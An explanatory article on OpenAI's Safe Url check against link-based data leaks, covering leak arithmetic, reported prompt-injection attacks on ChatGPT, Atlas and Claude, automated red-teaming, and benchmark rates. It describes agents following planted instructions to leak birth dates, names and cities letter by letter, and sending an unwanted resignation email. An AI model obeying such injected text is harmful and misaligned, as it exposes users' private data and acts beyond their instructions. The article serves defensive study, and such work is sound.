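*An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026) reports a later result that doesn't fit. A server log from 3 February 2026, six days after OpenAI's post, shows that ChatGPT 5.2 opened a newly built URL containing a fictitious user's date of birth.

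A gradual rollout would explain most of this. OpenAI may have applied the index check to images and displayed links around August 2025 and extended it to the agent's own browsing later, perhaps as part of the December fix, with some gaps remaining in February. This is a guess that only OpenAI could confirm.

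## How does OpenAI decide which links an agent may open by itself?

Safe Url decides by checking whether the exact URL is in a public web index, a record of URLs that a crawler found on public pages without access to any user's data. The decision doesn't depend on how well known the site is or how the model judges the link.

### The check step by step

According to OpenAI's January post, the check works like this:

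1. The agent proposes a URL. It may have found the URL in a search result, a web page or an email, or the model may have written it.
2. Before the agent opens it, the system looks for the same URL in the public web index.
3. If the URL is there, the agent opens the page or loads the image automatically.
4. If it isn't, the system treats the URL as unverified. It either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning and leaves the decision to them.

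The post doesn't explain how the system chooses between trying another website and showing a warning. Trying another website will often work if the user wants a fact that many sites carry, and it is the only option that lets a long task continue while the user is away. A warning makes more sense when the user wants one particular page.

The result of the lookup also depends on which URLs the system treats as the same. Newsletters often add a parameter to their links so that the publisher can see where its readers came from. The parameter changes the URL but not the page, so the version in an email may be missing from the index even if the plain version is there. The system could remove the parameter before the lookup, but it would then have to open the URL without the parameter too. Otherwise, an attacker could put data in whatever part the lookup ignored.

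OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* describes a similar decision for links in ChatGPT's answers. The user clicks these links, so there is no agent to redirect to another site, and the app asks the user to approve certain links before opening them.

### Why a public URL is unlikely to contain a secret

OpenAI bases its rule on the inference that a URL already on the public web, independently of a user's conversation, is unlikely to contain that user's secrets because nobody built it from that conversation.

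This works very well for long, random secrets. Suppose an attacker tricks an agent into adding an API key to a URL, and the key is 20 random characters, each a digit or an upper- or lower-case letter. There are 62^20, or about 7 × 10^35, possible keys. Even if the attacker had published a trillion URLs, each with a different guess, and the crawler had recorded them all, the chance that one of them contained the right key would be less than one in 10^23. A match would almost certainly mean that the key was already public.

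The inference is much weaker for facts with few possible values. A century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, so an attacker could publish a URL for each one in advance and see which one the agent opens.

This safeguard also depends on the crawler never getting URLs from users. OpenAI says that its crawler has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data, and that it discovers pages the way a search engine does. If the index also recorded every URL ChatGPT opened for someone, a user who approved one warning might add a URL containing their home address to the index, and any agent could then open it without asking.

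OpenAI's documentation for website owners suggests that the company keeps search crawling separate from page visits prompted by users. OpenAI lists OAI-SearchBot as the crawler for ChatGPT's search features and ChatGPT-User as the program that may visit a page when a user asks a question. ChatGPT-User doesn't crawl the web automatically, and OpenAI doesn't use it to determine what may appear in search.

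The documentation covers search and doesn't mention the link check, but two other sources connect them. When ChatGPT decides whether to ask for approval, it uses what OpenAI learned from scanning websites for search, according to the help page. Rehberger writes on Embrace The Red that OpenAI now has its own web index and also uses it to validate URLs.

A newer arrangement makes it harder for outsiders to judge how independent the crawler is. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI and Cloudflare, a company whose network handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, announced a pilot that feeds Cloudflare's data into OpenAI's search system. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the data cover content freshness, traffic quality and actual page changes. The companies didn't say what safeguards apply to the data.

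In *Making AI search smarter*, a post on Cloudflare's blog about its wider research programme, Conroy says the company plans to combine information that customers choose to share about their pages with its own data on human and bot traffic. Cloudflare limits the programme to search and shares no content.

Traffic records what people and agents open. If OpenAI's crawler ever used it to find a URL that nobody had published, the index would contain a URL learned from users, even if indirectly. Neither account suggests that this happens, and using traffic to detect changes to pages that are already public would be harmless. OpenAI could rule this out by accepting a URL for Safe Url only if the crawler had found it on a public page.

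### Why OpenAI didn't settle for a list of trusted sites

A simpler rule would let agents open only well-known websites. OpenAI agrees that this would help, but argues that redirects can defeat it and that it would cause too many warnings. The exact-URL rule largely solves the redirect problem but does less to reduce warnings.

Tenable had already shown with Bing links that redirects could defeat url_safe. The exact-URL rule limits what data a request can carry, so it matters less who receives it. Suppose an attacker plants instructions for an agent to put the user's email address into a redirect URL on a famous site. A list of trusted sites would let the URL through, but Safe Url should block it because the completed URL isn't in the index. If the agent instead opens a public redirect URL unchanged, it may still reach the attacker's server, but the redirecting site has no information from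 the conversation, so it can't add the user's secrets to the next URL.

An exception could arise when an agent browses while logged in to the user's accounts. A site that recognises the user might redirect the agent to a URL containing something that identifies them, even though the original URL contained nothing private. Checking every URL in a chain of redirects would catch this. OpenAI's post doesn't say whether the system does so, but its rule applies whenever an agent is "about to retrieve a URL automatically", which could well include the later URLs in a chain.

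OpenAI argues that a strict list would produce frequent false alarms because people visit far more than a handful of popular sites. People who see too many false alarms learn to click through them without thinking.

Safe Url avoids many of these because it also accepts pages on obscure sites if the crawler has found them. The index seems reasonably broad. *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that the index includes small sites. In October, Cloudflare said its signals had helped OpenAI index hundreds of millions of new pages (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Search Can Draw On More Pages After A Cloudflare Pilot*). If Safe Url uses the same index, an agent can now open each of those pages without a warning.

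OpenAI's crawler still doesn't reach a lot of the web. In January 2026, Cloudflare published figures, cited by PPC Land, showing that Google's search crawler accessed roughly 3.2 times as much web content as OpenAI's over two months. The figures don't measure the size of either index, but they suggest that a page can be easy to find on Google and still be unverified in ChatGPT.

The exact-URL rule also causes some false alarms that a site list wouldn't. A site list that included a large newspaper would accept a new article as soon as it was published, but Safe Url can accept it only after the crawler has found it. Faster crawling would shorten that delay, but it wouldn't help much with URLs that a site creates on request, such as the results of a flight search for particular dates, because often nobody has published those URLs before.

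Even a low rate of false alarms could cause the fatigue that OpenAI wants to avoid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of harmless URLs are missing from the index and that one URL in 10,000 contains stolen data. If every unverified URL triggered a warning, users would see about 300 false alarms for each real leak. A user could go years without seeing a warning that mattered, and would probably stop reading the warnings.

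ChatGPT avoids some of these warnings by sending the agent to another website. The user doesn't have to make a decision, but may get an answer from a worse source without knowing that the agent gave up on a better one. OpenAI's post gives no figures for how often either happens, so it's hard to tell how much fatigue the new rule prevents. Some independent experiments favour site lists despite OpenAI's objections.

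### How the rule treats different links

The table applies the published rule to some invented cases. OpenAI has not confirmed these results, and exceptions within the system could change them.

| Link | Expected result | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A news article published last month | In the index, so it opens | Correct |
| The same URL with the user's email address added | Not in the index, so the agent goes elsewhere or the user sees a warning | Correct block |
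| A redirect on a famous site, with private text added | Not in the index, so the same happens | Correct block |
| A redirect on a famous site that the crawler has already recorded | Opens and may lead to a different site | Acceptable for this kind of leak, though the page it leads to may be hostile |
| An article published minutes ago | Probably not in the index yet | False alarm |
| An article on a site that has opted out of OpenAI's catalogue | ChatGPT asks for confirmation | Usually a false alarm |
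| A private link to a shared document | Normally not in the index | Usually a false alarm if the user wanted the document |
| A URL that the user typed | Accepted for that chat, according to Embrace The Red | Reasonable, but the limits are unclear |
| A car search for the user's home town | Depends on whether that results page is public | Unclear |

The help page says that ChatGPT asks for confirmation for every link to a site that has opted out, however old or well known the page may be. This is deliberate, because OpenAI can't verify a URL against a catalogue that the site has asked to stay out of. Some news publishers do block AI crawlers, so a reader who follows one of them through ChatGPT might see the warning every day. If a publisher later allows the crawler, the warnings won't stop immediately. OpenAI says its search systems can take about 24 hours to adjust to the new settings, and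 the crawler presumably still has to find the pages after that.

Many services let users share a document through a private link, a URL containing a long random code that lets anyone who has it open the document. When an agent opens the link, it sends the code only to the service that created it, so it reveals nothing new. Safe Url can't account for this, because it checks whether the URL is public, not whether the receiving site already has the information in it. If an attacker gets the agent to copy the whole link into a URL on another site, the check blocks a real leak, since the combined URL won't be in the index.

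Private sharing links sometimes become public by accident. Security staff often submit suspicious URLs to scanning services, which commonly publish lists of what they have scanned. Mustafa, Rautenstrauch and colleagues built LeakyLinks, a system that looks for sensitive personal information exposed in this way, and used it to analyse three weeks of URLs from the public feeds of six such services. If OpenAI's crawler read one of these feeds, it could record a private link as public without having access to a user's account. A URL in the index can therefore contain private data, although the agent would reveal little by opening it because the link was already public.

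Rehberger is less certain about URLs that the user enters directly in a message, but his understanding is that ChatGPT treats them all as safe for the rest of that chat. This seems sensible for pages the user has chosen, since a warning would annoy them. But people also paste whole emails into ChatGPT, and an email can contain dozens of links that they haven't read. If ChatGPT accepts all of those, it may treat URLs written by a stranger as the user's own. Rehberger's description doesn't cover this case.

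In the car search example from OpenAI's help page, a user asks where to buy a car nearby, and ChatGPT, which knows that the user lives in London, offers a link to a results page for London. The link is helpful, but opening it also tells the car site where the user lives. If the site has a public page for London, the URL may be in the index and pass the check, even though ChatGPT chose it because of something the user had said. If the user lives in a village that nobody has searched for, the URL may be new and cause a warning. Both links reveal the same kind of information, so a user might reasonably disagree about which one deserves a warning.

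### What a user can judge from the warning

The warning dialog in OpenAI's January post displays the URL and lets the user copy the link or open it. OpenAI's March post describes the confirmation slightly differently, saying that ChatGPT shows the user the information that would be sent.

Users can judge a URL quite well when it contains a recognisable email address, a document title or a sentence from the chat, because they can ask whether the site needs that information for the task. For example, a car site needs a town to find cars nearby, but it doesn't need the name of the user's employer.

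A link is much harder to judge when its URL contains a long string of letters and numbers. Radware's ShadowLeak attack encoded an employee's details in such a string, but ordinary sites also use these strings for shared links, orders and logins. A user who doesn't know where the string came from can't tell by looking whether it is a harmless code or stolen data, so it is safer not to open the link.

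On its help page, OpenAI tells users to review the website a link goes to and make sure they trust it. This advice is good but limited, because it leaves users to make the same judgment that OpenAI rejected as a basis for its automatic check, and they are less able to make it than OpenAI is.

The option to copy the link could also mislead people into thinking that pasting a suspicious link into another browser is safer than opening it from ChatGPT. The other browser would send the same URL, including any private data in it, to the same site. Copying helps if the user removes the suspicious text before opening the link, though the page may not load without it.

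### Where the check applies

OpenAI's March list of what Safe Url covers includes bookmarks in Atlas and searches in Deep Research. OpenAI says Canvas and ChatGPT Apps "take a similar approach", which apparently means that their sandbox is a related protection rather than Safe Url itself.

OpenAI doesn't explain why it included bookmarks in its checks, and saving a bookmark doesn't normally send anything to the site. A likely reason is that an agent could save a URL containing private data and the user could open it later. The request would then look like an ordinary visit to a saved page.

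It makes sense to cover searches too, because a search query can contain private data just as a URL can. But it isn't obvious how the rule would work for them. People and agents constantly search for phrases that nobody has used before, so if Deep Research looked up each search as an exact URL, it would find most of them unverified. OpenAI doesn't say whether it checks the results that the agent wants to open or uses a different test for the query itself. A test for information from the conversation, which is how the March post describes Safe Url, would suit searches better than an index lookup.

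OpenAI has since released agents that do more without supervision. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (29 September 2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. They go through a separate check before they act. The March list is older than these agents, so it doesn't show whether Safe Url covers them. A warning is also less useful for an agent that works around the clock, because the user will often not be there to answer it.

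ChatGPT's agents may also be subject to an OpenAI safety check called Aura, which can stop them from opening a whole site, whereas Safe Url checks one URL at a time. Taylor (2026), in *OpenAI's Aura Safety Check Can Block Your Site From ChatGPT Browsing*, explains how website owners can identify Aura blocks and collect server logs and test results to support a request for review. If ChatGPT applies both Aura and Safe Url to the same request, an agent may be unable to open a page even though its exact URL is in the public web index.

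## How much can still leak through links that pass the check?

A URL that passes Safe Url is already public, so it is unlikely to contain anything secret. But an attacker who can see the requests learns which public URL the agent opened, and that choice can reveal private information. If planted instructions make the agent open one page for a married user and another for a single user, the attacker can tell from the site's log whether the user is married, although neither URL contains anything about the user.

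Radware's ZombieAgent attack leaked data one character at a time, using a different URL for each character. Under the new rule, the crawler must already have recorded those URLs, but that condition isn't hard to meet. Rehberger notes on Embrace The Red that a larger website or blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough for 26 letters and ten digits. The pages can be ordinary articles, so nothing about them would cause the crawler to skip them. Every URL passes the check, so the user sees no warning.

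### What one request can reveal

Information theory sets an upper limit on this kind of leak. The figures below are original arithmetic and come from neither OpenAI nor Rehberger.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An agent that opens one of N pages sends one of N possible signals, which carries at most log2 N bits. That is 5.17 bits for 36 pages and 9.97 bits for 1,000.

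If the agent makes k requests, each to one of N pages, and the attacker sees their order, there are N^k possible sequences. To identify a secret with certainty, the attacker needs at least one sequence for each value the secret could have. A random 16-digit number has 10^16 possible values (53.2 bits). With 36 pages, ten requests give about 3.7 × 10^15 sequences, which is too few, and eleven give about 1.3 × 10^17, which is enough. With 1,000 pages, six requests are enough.

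An agent that can open any URL can leak far more. A URL with room for 2,000 characters of data from a 64-character alphabet, in which each character carries 6 bits, can hold 2,000 × 6 = 12,000 bits. One request could leak any of the secrets in this table.

| Secret | Bits | Requests with 36 public pages | Requests with 1,000 public pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no fact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A birth date within a known century | 15.2 | 3 | 2 |
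| A six-digit login code | 19.9 | 4 | 2 |
| A random 16-digit number | 53.2 | 11 | 6 |
| A random 20-character API key | 119.1 | 24 | 12 |
| 2,000 random characters from a 64-character alphabet | 12,000 | 2,322 | 1,205 |

The check therefore greatly slows the theft of long texts, but it barely protects a yes-or-no fact. It also does little to protect login codes and birth dates, which can leak through a handful of page visits. That many visits is normal for an agent and wouldn't look suspicious.

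A long document can also contain a secret short enough to fit in one request. For example, a language model can read a 40-page contract and work out whether it concerns a takeover. The attacker has to know what to ask, so this method suits someone with a particular target better than someone who wants to copy whole mailboxes.

The table assumes ideal conditions for the attacker, in which the attacker sees every request in order and the agent never picks the wrong page. If the agent picked correctly 99% of the time, a secret that takes eleven requests to send would arrive intact in about 90% of attempts, while a message that takes 2,322 requests would almost never arrive without an error. A stolen email is still readable with a few wrong letters, but one wrong character makes an API key useless.

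The calculation also counts only the choice of page. An attacker might learn a little more from the timing of the requests, or from the agent's decision to open nothing. Some secrets can also be leaked in fewer bits than their length suggests because parts of them are predictable. For example, English text follows familiar patterns, and the first digits of a payment card number identify its issuer.

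Extra requests help an attacker much more than extra pages do. Going from 36 pages to 1,000 doesn't quite double the information each request can carry, whereas doubling the number of requests doubles the total. OpenAI would therefore gain more from limiting how many requests an agent can make to one site than from trying to keep suspicious pages out of its index. Rehberger suggested a limit of this kind on Embrace The Red in 2023, when he proposed capping the number of images in each answer.

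### A letter-by-letter leak from Claude

An attack on Anthropic's assistant Claude in July 2026 showed that a leak of this kind can work in practice. Willison (2026) reports that a website got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following links one letter at a time. The site showed the attack only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made it harder for people to spot. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself. It has since stopped Claude's page-fetching tool from following links in the pages it fetches.

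אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם's *The Read-Only Lie*, an analysis on a personal blog, credits the attack to Ayush Paul and estimates how much information it moved. Each page offered 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, so each choice carried 4.75 bits. The three facts came to roughly 30 characters, or about 143 bits, and Claude sent them all in one conversation turn. Paul had never told Claude the name of the city, which Claude inferred from the name of a high school hackathon. A user who checks only what they have typed could therefore underestimate what an agent can reveal.

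Safe Url would probably have stopped this version of the attack. On Paul's site, each URL was one character longer than the last, so every possible beginning of a name needed its own URL. To cover all ten-character names, the site would need 27^10 URLs, about 2 × 10^14, for the last character alone. No crawler would have recorded them all. Under OpenAI's rule, an attacker who wants to spell out arbitrary names must use a much smaller set of public pages, and the simplest way to do that is to have the agent visit some of them more than once.

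### Would it help to stop repeat visits?

On Embrace The Red, Rehberger proposes two defenses against those repeat visits. ChatGPT could cache each page, keeping a copy for a few minutes and using it if the agent opens the page again. Or it could refuse to open the same URL twice in one session. In both cases the attacker's server would receive only the first visit, so an attacker with one page per letter couldn't spell a word with a repeated letter, such as "hello". Rehberger hadn't tested whether ChatGPT already did either.

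How much this helps depends on whether the attacker can see the order of the requests. Suppose there are 36 public pages and the server receives at most one request for each. If the order is hidden, the attacker learns only which pages the agent opened. There are 2^36 possible combinations, so the total leak is at most 36 bits, however long the session lasts. An attacker trying to steal a random 16-digit number would still have about 146,000 candidates.

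If the order is visible, the agent can encode data in which pages it opens and in what order. There are about 10^42 possible sequences (the sum of 36!/(36 − k)! for every k from 0 to 36), or about 140 bits, which is enough for the API key in the table. The 16-digit number still takes only eleven requests, because eleven different pages out of 36 can appear in about 2.4 × 10^16 orders. However, the agent would need a more complicated code than one page per character and would probably make more mistakes.

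The lower limit is realistic mainly for images, because a browser may load several at once and Rehberger notes that the requests can arrive out of order. An agent that reads pages one after another leaves a log of its visits in order, so it is safer to assume the higher limit for browsing.

Both limits grow with the number of pages. An attacker with 1,000 public pages could receive up to 1,000 bits if the order is hidden and about 8,500 if it is visible. Both amounts are less than the 12,000 bits a single unrestricted URL can carry, but they are plenty for passwords and keys.

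The proposals work much better with the index check than they would alone. A cache treats a URL with a new parameter as a new page, so an attacker could normally bypass the cache by changing a few characters each time. Yang and colleagues varied a parameter in every trial of their ChatGPT experiments to reduce the effects of caching. Under Safe Url, each variation would have to be in the public web index before the agent could open it automatically.

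Of the two, caching seems the better default. A ban on repeat visits would interfere when a user asks an agent to watch a page for changes, while a copy a few minutes old is good enough for most tasks. Neither would stop a patient attacker, because a cached copy expires, a one-session ban ends with the session, and instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory can continue into the next chat. To close the channel completely, OpenAI would have to cut off the agent's live web access, as the optional Lockdown Mode does.

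Rehberger concludes that OpenAI's check is a significant improvement but doesn't fix every leak. An attacker who could once take a page of text in one request now needs over a thousand. Each request gives OpenAI another chance to notice the attack, and the company says it continuously monitors for evasion techniques. The check gives much less protection to a short secret, such as a diagnosis or a login code, because leaking it takes far fewer requests.

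### Tests since January 2026

Rehberger fears that a product team at OpenAI could leave the check out of a feature. The limits above would not apply to that feature, because the agent could put the data straight into a URL. The tests researchers have published since January are more relevant to this concern than to letter-by-letter leaks.

The most worrying result is the February server log that records ChatGPT 5.2 sending out a date of birth. ChatGPT made three page requests within five seconds, all from network addresses that Yang and colleagues attribute to its browsing tool, and the last request contained the whole date. With 36 public pages, an attacker would have needed at least three requests for a birth date alone.

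The request before it is also suspicious, because its URL contained a short code that looks like one of the parameters the researchers varied between trials. The crawler is therefore unlikely to have seen that exact URL before. If it hadn't, ChatGPT opened two URLs in a row that Safe Url should have treated as unverified. The log doesn't show why, but ChatGPT's behavior that day didn't match OpenAI's published rule.

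Data can also leave without the agent opening a link. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a hidden path to the internet from the isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code. A single malicious prompt could make ChatGPT send out the user's messages and uploaded files through this path. According to Check Point's *When AI Trust Breaks*, OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem and closed the path on 20 February 2026, and there was no sign that anyone had exploited it. The flaw was separate from Safe Url, but it shows that protecting users' data also depends on OpenAI finding every other way data can leave.

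Images could still leak some user data in spring 2026. *ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso in May 2026, reports that the ChatGPT website loaded images from the researchers' servers after a user asked for a summary of a web page. One of the images loaded through a link-shortening service, which redirects visitors to another site. Each time the answer appeared, the researchers' server received the user's network address, browser details and the exact time. The test didn't show that any text from the chat leaked. OpenAI couldn't reproduce the finding at first, and later marked a revised report as a duplicate of an earlier one.

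Permiso doesn't report whether the image URLs were in OpenAI's index. If they were, the check may have worked as designed, since the URLs contained no private data. The request alone still let an attacker confirm that a particular person had read a particular page through ChatGPT. Permiso points out that this yes-or-no fact could help someone prepare a more targeted attack.

In the most encouraging test, from August, Rahman and Kim (2026, *The Framing Gap*) gave ChatGPT a made-up secret in conversation and then asked it to summarise public web pages containing planted instructions. ChatGPT never revealed the secret in 48 valid trials, though its true leak rate could still be as high as 7.4% at the 95% confidence level. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that the researchers ran through the company's API, had followed some of the same instructions every time.

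It is hard to know how much Safe Url contributed to this result, if anything. Rahman and Kim counted a leak only if the secret appeared in ChatGPT's reply, so they didn't measure what ChatGPT sent out in URLs. They suggest several other explanations for the result, including a different underlying model, stricter instructions from OpenAI and a filter on the pages ChatGPT reads. They also left open whether an agent could leak a secret by splitting it across several requests. None of the other ChatGPT tests tried that either, so it isn't clear how close a real attack on ChatGPT could come to the limits in the table.

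## What protects users when a web page misleads the agent?

Safe Url doesn't check the content an agent reads after opening a page, and a misleading page or email can do damage without involving a URL. In a demonstration OpenAI published in December 2025, a user asked the agent in the Atlas browser to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a malicious email in the inbox, followed its instructions and sent the user's CEO a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

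OpenAI tries to protect users by training its models to ignore planted instructions, limiting what a misled agent can do, and giving users some control over the agent's access.

### An AI attacker that practises on Atlas

The attack in that demonstration came from an automated attacker, a language model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning. The model tried different things, received a reward when it got the browser agent to do something harmful, and gradually did more of what had earned the reward.

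While it prepares an attack, the attacker can rehearse:

1. It proposes a piece of text to plant where the agent will read it.
2. A simulator runs the agent as if it had met that text during a task.
3. The attacker receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. It revises the text and tries again, several times over, before it settles on a final version.

The record is much more useful to the attacker than a pass or fail would be, because it shows where an attempt went wrong. OpenAI doesn't show its models' full reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker has an advantage over criminals.

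OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because the harm it worries about, such as an unwanted bank transfer, can take an agent many steps to carry out, and whether the attack succeeded is clear only at the end. The method also improves with more computing power and better underlying models.

Most earlier automated testing had found simple failures, such as getting a model to output a particular phrase or make one unwanted tool call. OpenAI says its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. It also used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

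OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against attacks that beat the current one, and it had released one such version to all Atlas users by the time of the December post. The attacks also expose weaknesses outside the model, for example in monitoring or the safety instructions that accompany each task. If OpenAI sees criminals using a new technique, it can have the attacker imitate that technique and then train the agent against the resulting attacks.

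The post gives no success rates, so it is hard to tell how much the December update helped. If the software found new attack strategies that human testers had missed, human attackers can presumably find some that the software misses.

OpenAI has since built a newer automated attacker. It needed harder tests because its latest models had scored almost perfectly on the common ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company trained the attacker through self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another.

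### How often do attacks still succeed?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in tests based on GPT-Red, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attackers' success rate therefore fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeed less often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of them, so a good score on direct attacks is a poor guide to how a model will handle a hostile page.

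OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks. Its benchmark contains 1,810 indirect attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. The goals of the attacks include stealing or deleting data and making unauthorised payments. The published figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

Anthropic reported in July that, in its agent safety tests, Claude Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 on prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the Gray Swan results for both models. The table also includes two cheaper OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, whose scores come from 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on their system card.

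| Model | OpenAI's indirect attacks, average success | Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.20% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 2.0% |

The Gray Swan figures are higher partly because they allow for repeated attempts. An attack that works 0.6% of the time will succeed at least once in 15 independent attempts about 9% of the time. Real attackers can also try one person again or send the same email to many people. If Astra's 0.21% rate held in real use, an email that reached 100,000 agents would mislead about 210 of them.

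TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in the company's test environments, not the probability of a real breach. GPT-Red is probably a better attacker than most criminals, which would make the real rate lower, but a criminal with a new idea could succeed more often than it did.

The Gray Swan column suggests that Opus 5 may be considerably stronger than Astra, but the two companies could have used different selections of Gray Swan's attacks, so the improvement within each company is more reliable than the gap between them. Anthropic also found no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, which is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card for two later models, reports a further improvement against indirect injection.

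Astra's score is also a poor guide to ChatGPT's default models. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT on 7 October, paying users got GPT-6 Sol and users of the free and Go plans got GPT-6 Luna. In OpenAI's test, indirect attacks succeeded about 14 times as often against Sol as against Astra, and 20 times as often against Luna. Luna appears to have done worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, which TechRepublic puts at 2.94%, though OpenAI may have changed the test in between.

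Another test in the Astra card resembles the situation of an agent on a hostile website. OpenAI gave the agent a browsing task but no internet connection, only a simulated message board full of posts that urged it to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so Sol's 52% is not an estimate of how often it follows such instructions in ordinary use.

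A new model can lose some of its predecessor's robustness. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI saw the models' resistance to jailbreaks slip and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse, though jailbreaks are a different attack from prompt injection. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Such a model may be more careful in tests than in real use, which would inflate its scores.

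### When an attack reads like ordinary office mail

Another program could in principle remove malicious text before the agent sees it, in case the agent's training fails. Some security specialists recommend this kind of program, called an "AI firewall", which sits between the agent and the outside world and classifies incoming text as an attack or not.

In its March 2026 essay, OpenAI argues that filtering out malicious input doesn't usually work against the best attacks. Early prompt injections could be as simple as a Wikipedia edit that addressed AI agents directly, and models with no training against them often obeyed. As models became harder to fool, attackers turned to social engineering. One email that worked in half of OpenAI's tests read like routine correspondence between colleagues. OpenAI says that recognising such a message as malicious is as hard as detecting a lie, and that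 a filter often lacks the context to do it.

Suppose an email says that a supplier has changed banks and asks for future payments to go to a new account. A fraudster could write exactly the same words as the real supplier. A filter that checks only the text has to treat both emails alike, so it either lets the fraud through or blocks a genuine request. A careful employee would phone the supplier to check whether it had really changed banks.

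Filters can still catch crude attacks with little effort, and some can use other clues, such as the sender's address. OpenAI hasn't abandoned detection. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025), a Fortune article, quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, as saying that Atlas launched with new systems to detect and block prompt injection. The March essay is best read as an argument against relying on filters alone. The argument is persuasive, although OpenAI doesn't publish figures for how many attacks such filters miss.

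When the agent reads the email, it faces the same difficulty as the filter. It may do somewhat better because it knows what the user asked for and can sometimes search the rest of the mailbox, but it can't phone the supplier.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

OpenAI assumes that some manipulation will succeed and tries to limit the consequences. The essay compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. The worker acts for an employer but talks to strangers all day, some of whom will lie or make threats to get a refund. Because staff won't see through every lie, a sensible company uses software that caps the refunds each customer can receive and flags possible phishing emails, which limits the damage one deceived worker can do. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human in the agent's position would have, and to build those.

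The comparison with a support worker works less well for private data than for refunds. A company can cap its losses at, say, £50 per customer, but there is no equivalent cap for a diagnosis or a login code. Either may be all the attacker wants, and nobody can take it back once it is disclosed. A browser agent also has a broader job than a support worker, since it can do much of what its user can do online. And because many users share the same model, a lie that fools one user's agent may also fool the others, whereas a second support worker might not believe it.

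OpenAI borrows source-sink analysis from conventional security engineering to decide where the limits should go. Engineers look for paths that lead from a source, where an attacker can influence the system, to a sink, where a capability becomes dangerous. In the resignation demonstration, the source was the malicious email and the sink was the agent's ability to send email in the user's name.

In an ordinary program, engineers can often trace which inputs reach which operations. This is much harder with a language model, because anything it has read may affect anything it does afterwards. Once the agent has opened an untrusted page, any later message or purchase could result from an attacker's instructions. As with the lethal trifecta, restricting what the agent can do is more practical than restricting what it can read, so OpenAI puts checks on the agent's actions (the sinks). These checks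 include Safe Url and a request for confirmation before the agent sends an email. The request should have given the user in the demonstration a chance to stop the resignation email, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the agent asked.

This approach does little to stop false information. If a page contains an invented statistic about a medicine and the agent repeats it, the agent has sent nothing to a third party and taken no action that needs approval. The harm comes when the user believes the answer. The injection tests above don't measure wrong facts either, since they count only harmful actions. Users still have to check the source of any claim that matters to them.

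### Do confirmation requests work?

When Atlas's agent asks for approval, OpenAI tells users to check that the action is correct and that any information the agent is about to share is appropriate.

The Astra system card provides some evidence on how much this helps. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software, including email, messaging and sales applications. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the models with and without a written policy, on by default for users, that tells the models when to stop and get the user's approval.

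| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy made GPT-5.6 Sol much safer, especially for transactions. Astra was much safer to begin with and gained little from it. Its rate of data exfiltration rose slightly, probably by chance. A likely explanation is that a model asks for approval only if it identifies an action as sensitive. A purchase is easy to recognise, but an agent may not recognise that sharing a file with the wrong group discloses information.

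These tasks were designed to be confusing, but they mostly tested the agent's judgement rather than its resistance to an attacker. The results suggest that agents can send private data to the wrong place even when nobody is trying to steal it.

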